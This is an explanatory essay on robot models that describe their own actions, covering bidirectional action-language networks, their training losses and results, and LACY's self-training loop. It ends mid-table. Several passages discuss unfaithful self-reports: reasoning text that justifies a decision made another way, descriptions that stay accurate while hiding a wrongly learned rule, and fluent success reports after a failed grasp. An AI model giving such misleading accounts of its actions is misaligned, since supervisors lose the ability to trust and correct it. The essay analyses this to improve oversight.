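# Robots that describe their own actions: how the models are trained and how far their reports can be trusted

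## What it means for a robot to report its actions

A robot reports its actions when its software produces sentences about what the robot has just done, what it is about to do, or the steps that led to its next move. In many recent systems, one neural network produces both the sentences and the movements. These reports are partly meant to help people supervise robots. *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (DeChant and Bauer, 2022) gives the example of a robot that carries many loads of construction material from place to place. Watching it in real time would be impractical, so its operator needs a short account afterwards.

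In *Learning Bidirectional Action-Language Translation with Limited Supervision and Testing with Incongruent Input*, Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2023) put two coloured cubes on a simulated table in front of NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot. When NICO's left arm slides the blue cube sideways at the faster of two speeds, the matching sentence is "slide blue quickly". A single network converts sentences into movements when given the signal "execute", and movements into sentences when given the signal "describe". In both cases it also receives images from a camera in the robot's eye.

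*Language-to-action* means producing a movement from an instruction, and *action-to-language* means producing a sentence that describes a given movement. *LACY* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the first as mapping an image and an instruction to an action, and the second as mapping an image and an action to a sentence. A model trained for both directions is a *bidirectional model*.

### The numbers that move a robot

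A *policy* is the trained model that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, to its next movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's *proprioception* (readings of its own joint angles and gripper) at time $t$, and $A_t$ is a chunk of several future actions.

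For NICO, one action is a set of five joint values. A fast movement lasts 50 steps and a slow one 100, so "slide blue quickly" corresponds to 250 numbers. Other policies have different outputs, and many include a command to open or close a gripper. Hong and colleagues use just two points on the image of the table, one where the robot picks something up and one where it puts it down. The model in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) moves a pointer across a board with two-number displacements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines driving policies that output waypoints, each one a forward distance, a sideways distance and a heading relative to the car.

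A person cannot read intent from joint values. NICO's 250 values do not record that the cube was blue, and the same values would have made the robot slide the red cube if it had stood in the same spot. The colour is in the camera images, and whatever connected it to the choice of spot is inside the network. Keeping a complete log does not solve this. DeChant and Bauer point out that a neural policy that outputs only rotations and joint movements may leave no readable record of planning steps, and that a readable record of every turn and move would be far too long for anyone to use.

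A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a VLM that outputs robot movements. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes the two by their output. Developers usually make a VLA by taking a VLM trained on web data and fine-tuning it on robot data until it produces actions alongside text or instead of it. RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA, wrote its actions as text tokens, as it did words, which helps explain why people then wanted one model to produce both. NICO's network is a bidirectional model but not a VLA, with about 1.5 million parameters, a vocabulary of 22 words, and no pretrained language model underneath.

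By September 2026, a general language model could control simulated robot arms without any robot-specific fine-tuning. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly choose motion targets for two simulated arms. Its average success rate across 42 tasks was 22.48%, higher than that of any of the 40 public policies on the same benchmark, but it did poorly on tasks that needed precision. The notes the model writes as it works stay in its input, so they can affect its later movements.

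### Three kinds of report

The reports that robots produce differ in when the text appears and in whether the movement can depend on it.

| Kind of report | When the text appears | Can the movement depend on it? | With the blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | After the movement, or with a given movement as input | No | The arm has slid the cube; the model outputs "slide blue quickly" |
| Announcement | Together with the movement | Only if the words come first and feed into the movement | The model outputs "slide blue quickly" and the joint values in one answer |
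| Reasoning text | Before the movement, as an input to it | Yes, though it may not | The model writes "the instruction names blue, blue is on the left", then computes the joint values |

NICO's "describe" mode and DeChant and Bauer's summaries both give *descriptions*. The movement described need not be the robot's own, since an earlier version of NICO's network could also describe the actions of another agent across the table. A correct description therefore shows that the model recognises a movement, but not how that movement came about.

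An *announcement* tells a person what the robot is about to do. Wulff and colleagues trained a VLM to output a sentence about the next step and the action tokens in the same answer, and they tried both orders. The order matters because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the sentence can affect that step's action only if it comes first. In that case, the announcement also serves as reasoning text.

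*Reasoning text* is text that a policy writes before acting and then takes as input when it chooses the movement. In embodied chain-of-thought, one well-known form, the policy writes out a plan, the current subtask, the motion, the positions of objects and the position of the gripper before it acts. Foutter and colleagues split such a policy into two factors,

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o),$$

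where $o$ is the observation, $z$ the reasoning text and $a$ the action. The $o$ in the first factor is where the trouble starts. When the policy computes the action it has the text, but it still has the camera image too, and it may work from the image and ignore the text.

The text has more influence on the robot's actions in hierarchical systems, where one model writes a subtask and a separately trained policy carries it out. In Kadam and Parsa's formula for these systems, the lower policy receives the images, the proprioception and the subtask, but not the original instruction. If the instruction names the blue cube and the subtask names the red one, the lower policy cannot detect the mistake from its inputs.

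The literature uses terms more loosely than this. For example, *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses "language description" for text about actions the robot is *going to* perform.

### Four tests, and how a report passes one and fails another

A report is *accurate* if it is true of the scene and the movement. "Slide blue quickly" is accurate if the cube is blue and the arm moved it sideways at the faster of the two speeds. Accuracy is easy to check in NICO's world, which has only 36 combinations of action, colour and speed, but harder to check in real kitchens and on real roads.

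*Text-action agreement* is whether a robot's movement carries out what its announcement or reasoning text set out. A robot that announces "slide blue quickly" and then slides the blue cube slowly fails this test. Text can agree with the movement and still be partly false. For example, a robot might write "slide blue quickly, because the red cube blocks the other side" and then slide the blue cube quickly, even though the red cube blocks nothing.

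*Faithfulness* means that the report reflects the process that produced the movement. It is the hardest of the four to check, and its formal definition depends on what happens to the movement when someone changes the text. In an invented variant of the cube case, a policy has wrongly learned to slide whichever cube is on the left. A second network, which has no connection to the arm, receives the video and describes the movement. When the blue cube is on the left, the second network outputs "slide blue quickly", which is true. If the cubes are swapped, the arm slides the red one and the second network outputs "slide red quickly", which is also true. A supervisor who checked only accuracy would find every report correct and would wrongly expect the arm to go for the blue cube when told to.

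*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) pairs a network that controls a car's acceleration and course with a separate text generator. It distinguishes *introspective explanations*, which draw on the controller's internal state, from *rationalizations*, which justify its behaviour after the fact. In the introspective versions, the generator either reuses the controller's attention map (a weighting of the image regions that may influence its output) or learns to keep its own map close to the controller's. The rationalizing version does neither. Both kinds can produce true sentences about the road. Even the introspective versions are not fully faithful, because the generator can attend to the same traffic light as the controller but use it differently. The training sentences also came from people who watched dashcam video and had no access to the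 controller, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are often rationalizations themselves.

A report can also be faithful without agreeing with the movement. The words "slide blue quickly" may have steered the arm towards the blue cube, and the hand may then have slipped off it. In that case, the report reflected the process that guided the arm, even though the robot failed to carry out the slide.

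Whether a report is useful depends on the person and the job. NICO's three-word sentences have no word for left or right, or for where the cube will stop, so a true and faithful "slide blue quickly" is little help to someone worried about a glass at the edge of the table. People can also like a report that is not faithful. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) showed 53 adults three robots that moved identically through a game-like obstacle course. One robot gave humanlike reasons for its moves, one stated only the move ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. Participants were most satisfied with the reasons and least satisfied with the numbers. But the researchers had designed the reasons to resemble what a person would give, and they say the reasons need not match the system's real decision process. The ranking is reasonable support for using words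 over numbers, but it is very weak evidence that participants could have supervised the robot any better, since the study measured satisfaction.

### Transparency and explanation

"Slide blue quickly" covers what the arm does (slide the blue cube) and how (quickly), but not why. Wulff and colleagues use this distinction to separate two aims in robotics. *Transparency* mostly concerns the what and the how, which help a person infer the why, while *explainability* also covers the why itself.

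Not everyone draws the line there. Wulff and colleagues take the distinction from *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (Schött, Amin and Butz, 2023), but that survey found no uniform terminology in the 71 papers it reviewed. Only 22 of them defined the concept, and the survey quotes a definition of transparency that includes the why. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) lists some authors who equate transparency with predictability and others who equate it with offering explanations. A robot can also convey its aim without words, by moving in a way that makes the goal obvious early. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls this *legibility* and distinguishes it from explainability.

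The distinction is worth keeping, whatever the two kinds of sentence are called, because they need different evidence. Video can show whether the arm slid the blue cube quickly. The claim that it did so "because the instruction named the blue cube" is about causes, so testing it requires changing the instruction or the cubes and seeing what the arm does. Kim and colleagues separated the two kinds in their data by giving annotators a box for each, so "The car is moving into the left lane" went into one and "because the school bus in front of it is stopping" into the other.

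### Does acting and describing in one model make a robot more transparent?

Wulff and colleagues are concerned with the person working beside the robot. As robots become more autonomous, that person often cannot tell what a robot will do until it acts, and loses trust in it when it behaves unexpectedly. Most training aims at completing the task and treats communication separately or not at all. Wulff and colleagues want to build transparency into the learning process from the beginning, with one model producing both the action and the statement about it.

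Hong and colleagues argue that a policy that learns only to turn language into actions can execute tasks without much grasp of the context, which limits how well it generalises and how well it can explain itself. They note that people can watch someone move toy blocks, put the steps into words, and repeat the task from the words alone. They expect a model that also learns to turn actions into language to form richer internal representations. *What's on Your Mind, NICO?* (Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same robot as the cube case, adds that people attribute thoughts and intentions to robots anyway, sometimes falsely, and that the robot's explanations should give people a better picture and keep correcting it.

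The reason for doubt is that none of this links a particular sentence to a particular movement. Foutter and colleagues distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action, and argue that a policy can have the first without the second. In their example, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane. The policy writes that the adjacent lane is clear and that the dashed centre line permits crossing, then changes lanes, so the text and action agree. But if those reasons determined the manoeuvre, the policy should drive straight on when the tree is removed, and agreement in the original scene cannot establish that it would. The text may be a justification for a decision the network had already computed in some other way. Foutter and colleagues want developers to train for faithfulness directly, because they expect it to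 matter most in rare situations where the policy has little experience to draw on.

Wulff and colleagues concede that generating both outputs does not guarantee that the description fits the trajectory the robot executes. The dispute is about whether sharing a network means sharing a computation, and I see no reason to assume that it does.

NICO's training compares the words with the correct sentence and the joint values with the correct movement, but never compares the words with the joint values. Hong and colleagues do report much higher task success for their bidirectional model, which fits the idea of richer representations. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of function, because learning to describe helped the robot act. It doesn't show whether the sentence "slide blue quickly" had anything to do with why the arm went to the blue cube.

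## Training small models that translate between movements and sentences

The network that translates between "slide blue quickly" and joint values is one of the small bidirectional models that research groups, mainly in Japan and Germany, have developed since 2007. The full training objective for these models can be written in a few lines of mathematics, so it is possible to trace what their descriptions depend on.

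The models have to connect a few words with a long series of joint values. A sentence about moving a cube can match different movements, depending on where the cube is, and several sentences can correctly describe the same movement. Most of these models compress each movement and each sentence into a short list of numbers, called a *code*. Training makes the code of a movement nearly equal to the code of its sentence.

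### Two networks with matching codes

Ogata, Murase and colleagues (2007) built an early version for Robovie-IIs, a humanoid robot that moved its hand between four coloured areas on a real table. They used two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. One learned to predict the next joint angles and camera readings, and the other learned to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 17. Each network also had four extra inputs that stay constant throughout a sequence and serve as its code. Training adjusted the movement's code $p_M$ and the sentence's code $p_L$ by

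$$\delta p_M = \alpha\, e_M + \beta_M (p_L - p_M), \qquad \delta p_L = \alpha\, e_L + \beta_L (p_M - p_L),$$

where $e_M$ and $e_L$ are the prediction errors passed back to the codes, and $\alpha$, $\beta_M$ and $\beta_L$ set the size of the steps. The second term in each equation pulls the two codes towards each other.

To describe a movement, the software searches for the code that best lets the movement network reproduce it, then runs the sentence network with that code to produce a sentence. The training data included 10 of the 12 possible moves between the areas. Ogata and colleagues obtained appropriate sentences for 24 movements, four of which were not in the training data.

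When the sentence network activated several words at once, the software built a sentence from each one, generated a movement from each sentence, and kept the sentence whose movement was closest to the original. For a slow move from the blue area to the yellow one, the candidate sentences included "Move to red slowly", but the software kept "Move to yellow slowly".

In 2018, Yamada, Matsunaga and Ogata replaced the search with a pair of *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input into a code and then rebuild the input from it. They called the result a paired recurrent autoencoder (PRAE). In *Learning of Language Grounding in Robot Behavior by Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Yamada gives safety as a reason for having robots describe their actions. Service robots touch people and can injure them, so their behaviour should be easy to understand when someone investigates an accident.

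PRAE works in four steps:

1. An action encoder reads the joint angles and image features of a movement and outputs a code. An action decoder rebuilds the joint angles from that code.
2. A language encoder reads the sentence word by word and outputs a second code. A language decoder rebuilds the sentence from it.
3. During training, a *binding loss* pulls the two codes of a matching pair together and pushes the codes of mismatched pairs apart.
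4. After training, the user combines half of one autoencoder with half of the other. For a description, the code from the action encoder goes into the language decoder. For a movement, the code from the language encoder goes into the action decoder.

No connection runs between the two autoencoders. They work together only because the binding loss has made their codes interchangeable.

### What the training rewards

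Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Embodying pre-trained word embeddings through robot actions*, train PRAE by minimising the sum of three losses. The first two measure how well each autoencoder rebuilds its input:

$$L_{\text{lang}} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\sum_{w} x_{t+1}(w)\log y_t(w), \qquad L_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M-1}\lVert j_{t+1}-\hat{\jmath}_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

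In $L_{\text{lang}}$, $x_{t+1}(w)$ is 1 for the correct next word and 0 for every other word, and $y_t(w)$ is the probability the decoder gives to $w$. This loss is small when the correct words get high probabilities. $L_{\text{act}}$ is the average squared distance between the recorded joint values $j$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{\jmath}$. $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the sentence and the movement.

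The third is the binding loss. For a batch of pairs, with $z_i^{\text{act}}$ the code of movement $i$, $z_i^{\text{lang}}$ the code of its sentence, and $\psi$ the ordinary straight-line distance, it is

$$L_{\text{bind}} = \sum_i \psi(z_i^{\text{act}}, z_i^{\text{lang}}) + \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{0,\; \Delta + \psi(z_i^{\text{act}}, z_i^{\text{lang}}) - \psi(z_i^{\text{act}}, z_j^{\text{lang}})\}.$$

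The first sum penalises any distance between a movement and its own sentence. The second penalises a wrong sentence unless it is at least the margin $\Delta$ further from the movement than the right one. Toyoda and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 1. If the code of NICO's movement is 0.4 from "slide blue quickly" and 0.9 from "slide red quickly", the first sum adds 0.4 and the second adds 1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. The second penalty disappears once the wrong sentence is at least 1.4 away.

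Toyoda and colleagues trained an extended PRAE on recordings of NAO, a small humanoid robot, pushing, pulling and sliding coloured cubes. They added a layer that adjusts word vectors learned from a large body of text to fit the robot's experience. For 18 combinations of action and cube arrangement that were not in the training data, 98.89% of the descriptions were correct. The researchers also played the generated movements back on the real robot. For those 18 combinations, 94.44% of the movements succeeded with familiar words, and 55.56% succeeded with three unfamiliar synonyms. One cause of failure was "olive", which was grouped with words for green but made the robot act on the red cube.

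### Several sentences for one movement

In PRAE's original form, each movement has exactly one correct sentence. The variational version, PVAE, allows several. *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning* (Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues, 2022) gave every word in NICO's vocabulary an alternative, such as "azure" for "blue" and "move-sideways" for "slide". With two choices for each of three words, every movement has eight correct sentences.

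A PRAE encoder always gives the same code for the same movement, so its language decoder has to learn eight targets from a single point. In PVAE, the encoder outputs a centre $z_{\text{mean}}$ and a spread $z_{\text{var}}$, and the code is

$$z = z_{\text{mean}} + z_{\text{var}}\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The decoder therefore receives slightly different codes for the same movement, and a whole neighbourhood of codes comes to stand for the eight sentences. The full loss is

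$$L = L_{\text{lang}} + L_{\text{act}} + 2L_{\text{bind}} + D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{lang}} + D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{act}}.$$

The two $D_{\text{KL}}$ terms are standard for variational autoencoders and keep the distributions of codes close to a fixed bell curve. The binding loss applies to the centres of these distributions, without the noise.

With six cube colours, PRAE described 33.3% of the test movements correctly and PVAE described 100%. Only part of that gain comes from the noise, because the successful PVAE also processed the red, green and blue channels of the camera image separately, which helped it tell the cubes apart. Without this change, PVAE reached 61.57%, and many of its errors were wrong colours. Özdemir and colleagues did not report PRAE with separate channels, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed. They argue that ordinary autoencoders lack the capacity to match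 one movement with several descriptions. This is hard to accept, because the extended PRAE on NAO handled several synonyms per word without any noise, though with different word inputs and more training data.

The same researchers inspected the codes in a variant that reads sentences with BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They found directions in the codes that separated the verbs, the colours and the speeds, but none that separated left from right. The binding loss had grouped the movements by their captions. The codes for "push red slowly" were close together whether the arm had pushed the left cube or the right one, but the codes for the same arm movement were far apart when it pulled a red cube and when it pulled a yellow one.

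NICO's captions never mention position, so training does little to preserve it in the shared code, and a language decoder that works from the code alone cannot reliably report it. More detailed reports would require new captions and further training. The arm can still reach the blue cube because the action decoder receives the camera images separately and can find the cube in them.

### A signal word that sets the direction

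With PRAE and PVAE, someone has to choose the direction of translation in advance and connect the right encoder to the right decoder. *Learning Flexible Translation between Robot Actions and Language Descriptions* (Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues, 2022) removed this step with the paired gated autoencoder (PGAE). A signal at the start of the language input sets the task, and the whole network runs every time.

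When the signal is "describe", the network receives the full movement and its images, but almost no text besides the signal. It should output the sentence and joint values that hold the arm still in its final position. When the signal is "execute", it receives the full sentence but only the first step of the movement, and it should output the complete series of joint values. "Repeat action" trains it to rebuild a movement, and "repeat language" trains it to rebuild a sentence. A fifth signal, "repeat both", gives it a movement and its sentence together and is used only in training.

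PGAE has no binding loss. It merges the two inputs into one code $h$ through a learned gate $g$:

$$h = g\odot A + (1-g)\odot L, \qquad g = \sigma(W[a;\ell]+b).$$

Here $a$ and $\ell$ are the outputs of the action and language encoders, $A$ and $L$ are transformed versions of them, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ keeps each entry of $g$ between 0 and 1. When an entry is near 1, that part of the code comes mostly from the movement, and when it is near 0, it comes mostly from the text. Both decoders then work from $h$.

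This flexibility reduced accuracy somewhat. PGAE described 93.05% of the test movements correctly, compared with 100% for PVAE. Özdemir and colleagues also trained a version on images of a second agent that sat opposite NICO and did the same actions. This version described 80.56% of NICO's own movements correctly and 65.28% of the other agent's. Because the two face each other, a pull by the other agent can look like a push by NICO.

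### PTAE and the cost of paired examples

Recordings of movements are relatively easy to collect because a robot can produce them all day, but someone has to write the sentences that match them. The paired transformed autoencoder (PTAE) is the version of NICO's network that needs the fewest matched examples. It replaces PGAE's gate with a transformer, the kind of network that large language models use.

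For each item in the language input, the transformer computes a weight for every time step of the movement and uses these weights to combine the joint values and image features. It then averages the results into one code of 256 numbers. One decoder produces words from this code, and another produces joint values. The loss is $L_{\text{lang}} + L_{\text{act}}$.

Özdemir and colleagues trained it on simulated recordings of NICO with two cubes. The recordings cover 12 actions (three types, two positions and two speeds) and 12 arrangements of coloured cubes, which makes 144 combinations. They recorded each combination six times with small random variations, giving 864 samples, and used 648 for training and 216 for testing.

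Every description has an action word, a colour word and a speed word, in that order. Three actions, six colours and two speeds give 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 meanings, and synonyms bring the number of possible sentences to 6 × 12 × 4 = 288. A network that guessed at random among the meanings would be right 2.78% of the time.

To find out how many matched examples the network needs, the researchers used only a fraction of the training samples for "describe" and "execute". They used the rest only for the two "repeat" tasks, so the network was trained to reconstruct those movements and sentences without being shown which belonged together.

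| Share of training samples with matched sentences | Approximate number | Correct descriptions by PTAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 130 | 100% |
| 10% | 65 | 81% |
| 2% | 13 | more than half |
| 1% | 7 | about a third |

PGAE had already fallen below 80% when half of the samples had matched sentences. The result with seven examples, a third, is about twelve times the chance level. The vocabulary has 22 words, and seven three-word sentences can include at most 21 of them. The network must have combined what it learned from those examples with the structure it learned from the repetition tasks.

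Movements lost less accuracy than descriptions. With seven matched examples, PTAE's joint values were off by a little over 4% of their range, compared with almost 14% for PGAE.

An easier version of the experiment gave better results. When the researchers kept all the matched samples but used them in only 1% of the training steps, PTAE still described every test movement correctly, and PGAE described 36% correctly. This reduces the computing time spent on matched samples, but someone still has to write all the sentences. The experiment with fewer matched samples is a better guide to how much labelling is needed, although its results are also optimistic because its unmatched movements and sentences came from the same simulated scenes as the matched ones. Recordings and text from elsewhere would match less closely.

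### Human motion and freer sentences

Researchers have also applied the approach to human motion, using sentences longer than three words. In *Learning a bidirectional mapping between human whole-body motion and natural language*, Plappert, Mandery and Asfour (2017) used 2,846 motion-capture recordings of people and 6,187 sentences describing the motions. The motions included walking, waving, kicking and dancing, and each was represented as 44 joint angles over time. Their system described motions in sentences such as "a person stomps his left foot". It could also generate motions from sentences, and would wave the left hand, the right hand or both depending on the sentence.

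They trained a separate network for each direction, and the two share no weights, so their mapping is bidirectional but their model is not bidirectional in the way NICO's network is. A system can therefore get good results in both directions even if acting and describing share nothing internally.

Scoring free sentences is harder because many sentences can be right. Plappert and colleagues used BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a sentence's words and short phrases overlap with human reference sentences. Their best descriptions scored 0.338 on test motions. For the other direction, they generated a motion from a sentence, turned it back into a sentence with the describing network, and compared that with the human sentences, which gave a score of 0.249.

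Both networks confused wiping a surface with mixing something in a bowl, because the joint angles are similar and the data contained no objects. A round trip through both networks could miss this error, since a sentence about wiping might be translated into a mixing motion and then back into a sentence about wiping.

*Learning Bidirectional Translation between Descriptions and Actions with Small Paired Data* (Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022) uses the same collection to study the shortage of matched pairs. First, the action and language autoencoders learn separately to rebuild 4,368 unmatched movements and sentences, with the loss $L_{\text{lang}} + L_{\text{act}}$. Then the whole model trains on 100 to 500 matched pairs with the binding loss added. PTAE, by contrast, mixes repetition and translation throughout a single training run.

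The table gives their BLEU scores, averaged over three training runs. For the last two columns, the model turned a sentence into a movement, and a reference model trained on all the pairs turned that movement back into a sentence.

| Matched pairs | Description, pairs only | Description, two stages | Round trip, pairs only | Round trip, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.217 | 0.232 |
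| 250 | 0.218 | 0.234 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| 500 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.228 | 0.242 |
| 4,368 | 0.269 | not applicable | 0.259 | not applicable |

The first stage helps only a little. With 100 pairs, the descriptions barely improve. With 500, BLEU rises slightly, while a score that compares the meanings of whole sentences falls from 0.612 to 0.603. The first stage helps more consistently with generating movements, and Toyoda and colleagues suggest that this stage gave the model a more varied representation of actions than of sentences.

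PTAE's results look far better, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. PTAE chose among 36 meanings in a fixed word order, while the human-motion model had a vocabulary of 1,331 words and free sentences of up to 38 words, including start and end markers. I think Toyoda and colleagues' modest gains are the more realistic forecast for a robot with an open vocabulary, and PTAE's curve is a best case for a narrow, well-defined task.

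### When the sentence and the movement disagree

A description is of little use to a supervisor if the model just copies the instruction. For example, someone might tell NICO to slide the blue cube, and it might slide the red one. If the describing network receives both the instruction and the recording, will its sentence match the instruction or the recording?

Özdemir and colleagues tested the trained PTAE by giving it an extra input that contradicted the correct answer. For a recording of "push red slowly", for example, the false sentence might be "push green slowly", with one wrong word, or "pull green fast", with three. When the correct answer depended on the sentence, they added a recording of a different movement.

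| Signal | Conflicting input | Result without conflict | Result with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | False sentence | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Repeat action | False sentence | 1.03% joint error | 1.09% joint error |
| Execute | Different movement | 0.99% joint error | 4.95% joint error |
| Repeat language | Different movement | 100% correct | 0% correct |

The 95% result is for the case where all three words were wrong. PTAE's descriptions therefore depend far more on the movement and the images than on the accompanying text. A supervisor reviewing the robot's actions afterwards would want this, since a false or disobeyed instruction would seldom appear in the report.

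The last row, for the signal "repeat language", is less reassuring. The network only has to output the sentence it has just received, but it failed every time the movement conflicted with that sentence, even when the two differed only in action type, position or speed. A robot that reads an instruction back to a person before acting would need to repeat the sentence whatever the movement, because the person wants to hear what the robot received.

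Özdemir and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the imbalance. One is the design of the transformer, in which the text supplies only the *queries* that determine the weights, while the movement supplies both the *keys* that the queries are matched against and the *values* that are mixed. The other is that the movement input contains more information. The images show where each cube is, which a sentence such as "pull red slowly" does not. Conflicts in the images alone or in the joint values alone still did more damage than false sentences, so the number of inputs is not the whole explanation.

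The result may also partly reflect unfamiliar input, since PTAE's training included no contradictory input. If PTAE kept PGAE's inputs for each signal, it also never received a full sentence and a full movement together, because it dropped the "repeat both" signal. The test would then measure how the network handles an unfamiliar combination as well as which input it favours. The result applies only to this network and its training, so a developer would have to repeat the test on any other model.

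Even a perfect score in the "describe" row would measure accuracy, not faithfulness, because the network receives the movement only after it is complete.

### Why the results do not transfer directly, and what came next

PTAE achieved its perfect scores with a tiny vocabulary, in simulated scenes with only two cubes. Both Ogata's group and Toyoda and colleagues used real robots, but their tabletop scenes and sentences were similarly restricted.

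The most serious gap for supervision is that NICO's data has no failed actions, which are the ones a supervisor most needs reported. Software computed every arm movement in advance, and every caption names an action that went as planned. If the hand slipped off the blue cube, no sentence in the training set would fit. The network would most likely still produce a fluent sentence such as "slide blue quickly", because it was never trained to produce anything else.

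The joint errors were low, but they might be higher on a working robot. While PTAE's action decoder generates a movement, it receives images from the recording of the correct movement. On a working robot, the images would show the effects of the network's own mistakes, which could then grow. Özdemir and colleagues never ran PVAE's generated joint values in the simulator and reported only that these values were very close to the recorded ones. Toyoda and colleagues played the movements back on a NAO robot, which is stronger evidence.

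Models that start from large pretrained networks have since replaced these small translators. *Embodied Crossmodal Language Learning Using Neurocognitively Plausible Mechanisms* (Özdemir, 2024) describes how the same Hamburg group made this change. The group first used reinforcement learning to make the movements more precise, but the model could still handle only language about its tasks. The group then created CrossT5, which builds the bidirectional translator into a large language model to give it broader language skills.

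The group's later system for the real NICO, ELMiRA, combines separate pretrained models for vision and language, speech, and object detection with a motion planner and a solver that computes the joint angles. It can hold an open-ended conversation and handle objects outside a fixed list. But different components produce its words and its joint values, which no longer have the shared code that once linked them. Other researchers kept both directions in one model by fine-tuning a vision-language model to act and to describe actions. They used the reverse direction to check the output, as had been done with Robovie-IIs in 2007.

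## Training one vision-language model to act, describe and check itself

Hong and colleagues built LACY (Language-Action CYcle), a bidirectional model for pick-and-place moves, by fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT, an openly available VLM. They trained it to act, to describe actions, and to judge whether two sentences agree. With these three skills, the model can produce new training examples and select which ones to keep, without a person labelling anything.

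### One model, three tasks

The coordinates of LACY's pick and place points run from 0 to 1, starting at the top left corner of the camera image, so a larger second number means a lower point.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Image and instruction | Pick point and place point |
| Describe | Image, pick point and place point | A sentence |
| Judge | Image and two sentences | 1 if the sentences agree, 0 if they do not |

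In the judging task, the model never receives the two points, so it can compare what two sentences mean in a scene but not check either sentence against the action.

Before each task, the model lists the name and centre coordinates of each object in the image. It then completes the task with this list in its input. When Hong and colleagues trained a version without the list, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% for acting, from 80% to 43% for describing, and from 92% to 84% for judging.

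The training sentences come from templates. An absolute sentence places the object in one of nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid, such as "the middle left of the workspace". A relative sentence places it by reference to a neighbouring object, such as "to the top right of the mustard bottle". The choice depends on the distance between the place point and the nearest object, on the same 0-to-1 scale. A relative sentence is allowed below 0.3 and an absolute one above 0.15, so either can appear between the two values. Hong and colleagues chose these thresholds because they gave a balanced mix.

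The model first learns only to list objects, using 8,000 images labelled with each object's name and centre. It then learns all three tasks from 1,000 demonstrations, or 4,000 in the largest version. Hong and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and ran everything on a single graphics processor.

### How the model makes its own training data

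The self-training loop goes through the demonstrations one at a time:

1. The model reads the image and the instruction and outputs an action.
2. It reads the same image and its own action, and writes a new description.
3. It judges whether the new description agrees with the original instruction, and the software turns the result into a score $c$.
4. If $c$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the software treats the case as already mastered and moves on.
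5. If $c$ is lower, the model samples $N$ different actions for the same instruction, and $N$ descriptions of each action.
6. The model judges every one of these descriptions against the instruction. The software keeps an action if at least half of its descriptions reach $\tau$.
7. Hong and colleagues merge the kept actions with the original data and fine-tune again from the base model, so that the model does not lose what it learned from the originals.

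The score comes from the numbers behind the judge's answer. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token. With $z_1$ as the logit for "1" and $z_0$ as the logit for "0",

$$c = \sigma(z_1 - z_0) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}.$$

A value near 1 means a confident "agree", and 0.5 means the two answers are equally likely. Hong and colleagues read the logits because the confidence figures a VLM writes as text can be unreliable.

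In this example with invented numbers, $\tau$ is 0.8 and $N$ is 4. A yellow block is at (0.30, 0.62) and a mustard bottle is at (0.55, 0.40). The instruction is to place the block to the top right of the bottle. On the first pass, the model picks the correct block but chooses (0.63, 0.48) as the place point, which is below and to the right of the bottle. That point is 0.11 from the bottle, so only a relative sentence fits, and the new description puts the block to the bottom right of the bottle. The judge's logits are $z_1 = -0.6$ and $z_0 = 1.4$, which gives $c = \sigma(-2) = 0.12$. This is below $\tau$, so the model samples four more actions.

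| Sampled place point | Where it is | Descriptions scoring 0.8 or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.63, 0.32) | Top right of the bottle | 3 of 4 | Kept |
| (0.62, 0.33) | Top right of the bottle | 4 of 4 | Kept |
| (0.65, 0.41) | Right of the bottle | 1 of 4 | Dropped |
| (0.63, 0.47) | Bottom right of the bottle | 0 of 4 | Dropped |

The vote rejected the third action, but a rule that accepted the first match would have kept it, because one of its four descriptions wrongly put the block at the top right. The method takes extra computing time. This one instruction required 39 runs of the model: three on the first pass, four to sample actions, 16 to describe them and 16 to judge the descriptions.

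The training set gains two examples that reuse the original image and instruction, so the loop adds no new scenes or sentences. But because retraining covers all the tasks, the model also learns to describe a kept action's two points with the original instruction. If the action was wrong, the model learns the mistake in both acting and describing.

### What joint training and the loop added

Hong and colleagues compared three versions on 100 simulated scenes that were not in the training data. All three started from 1,000 demonstrations.

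| Version | Acting | Describing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
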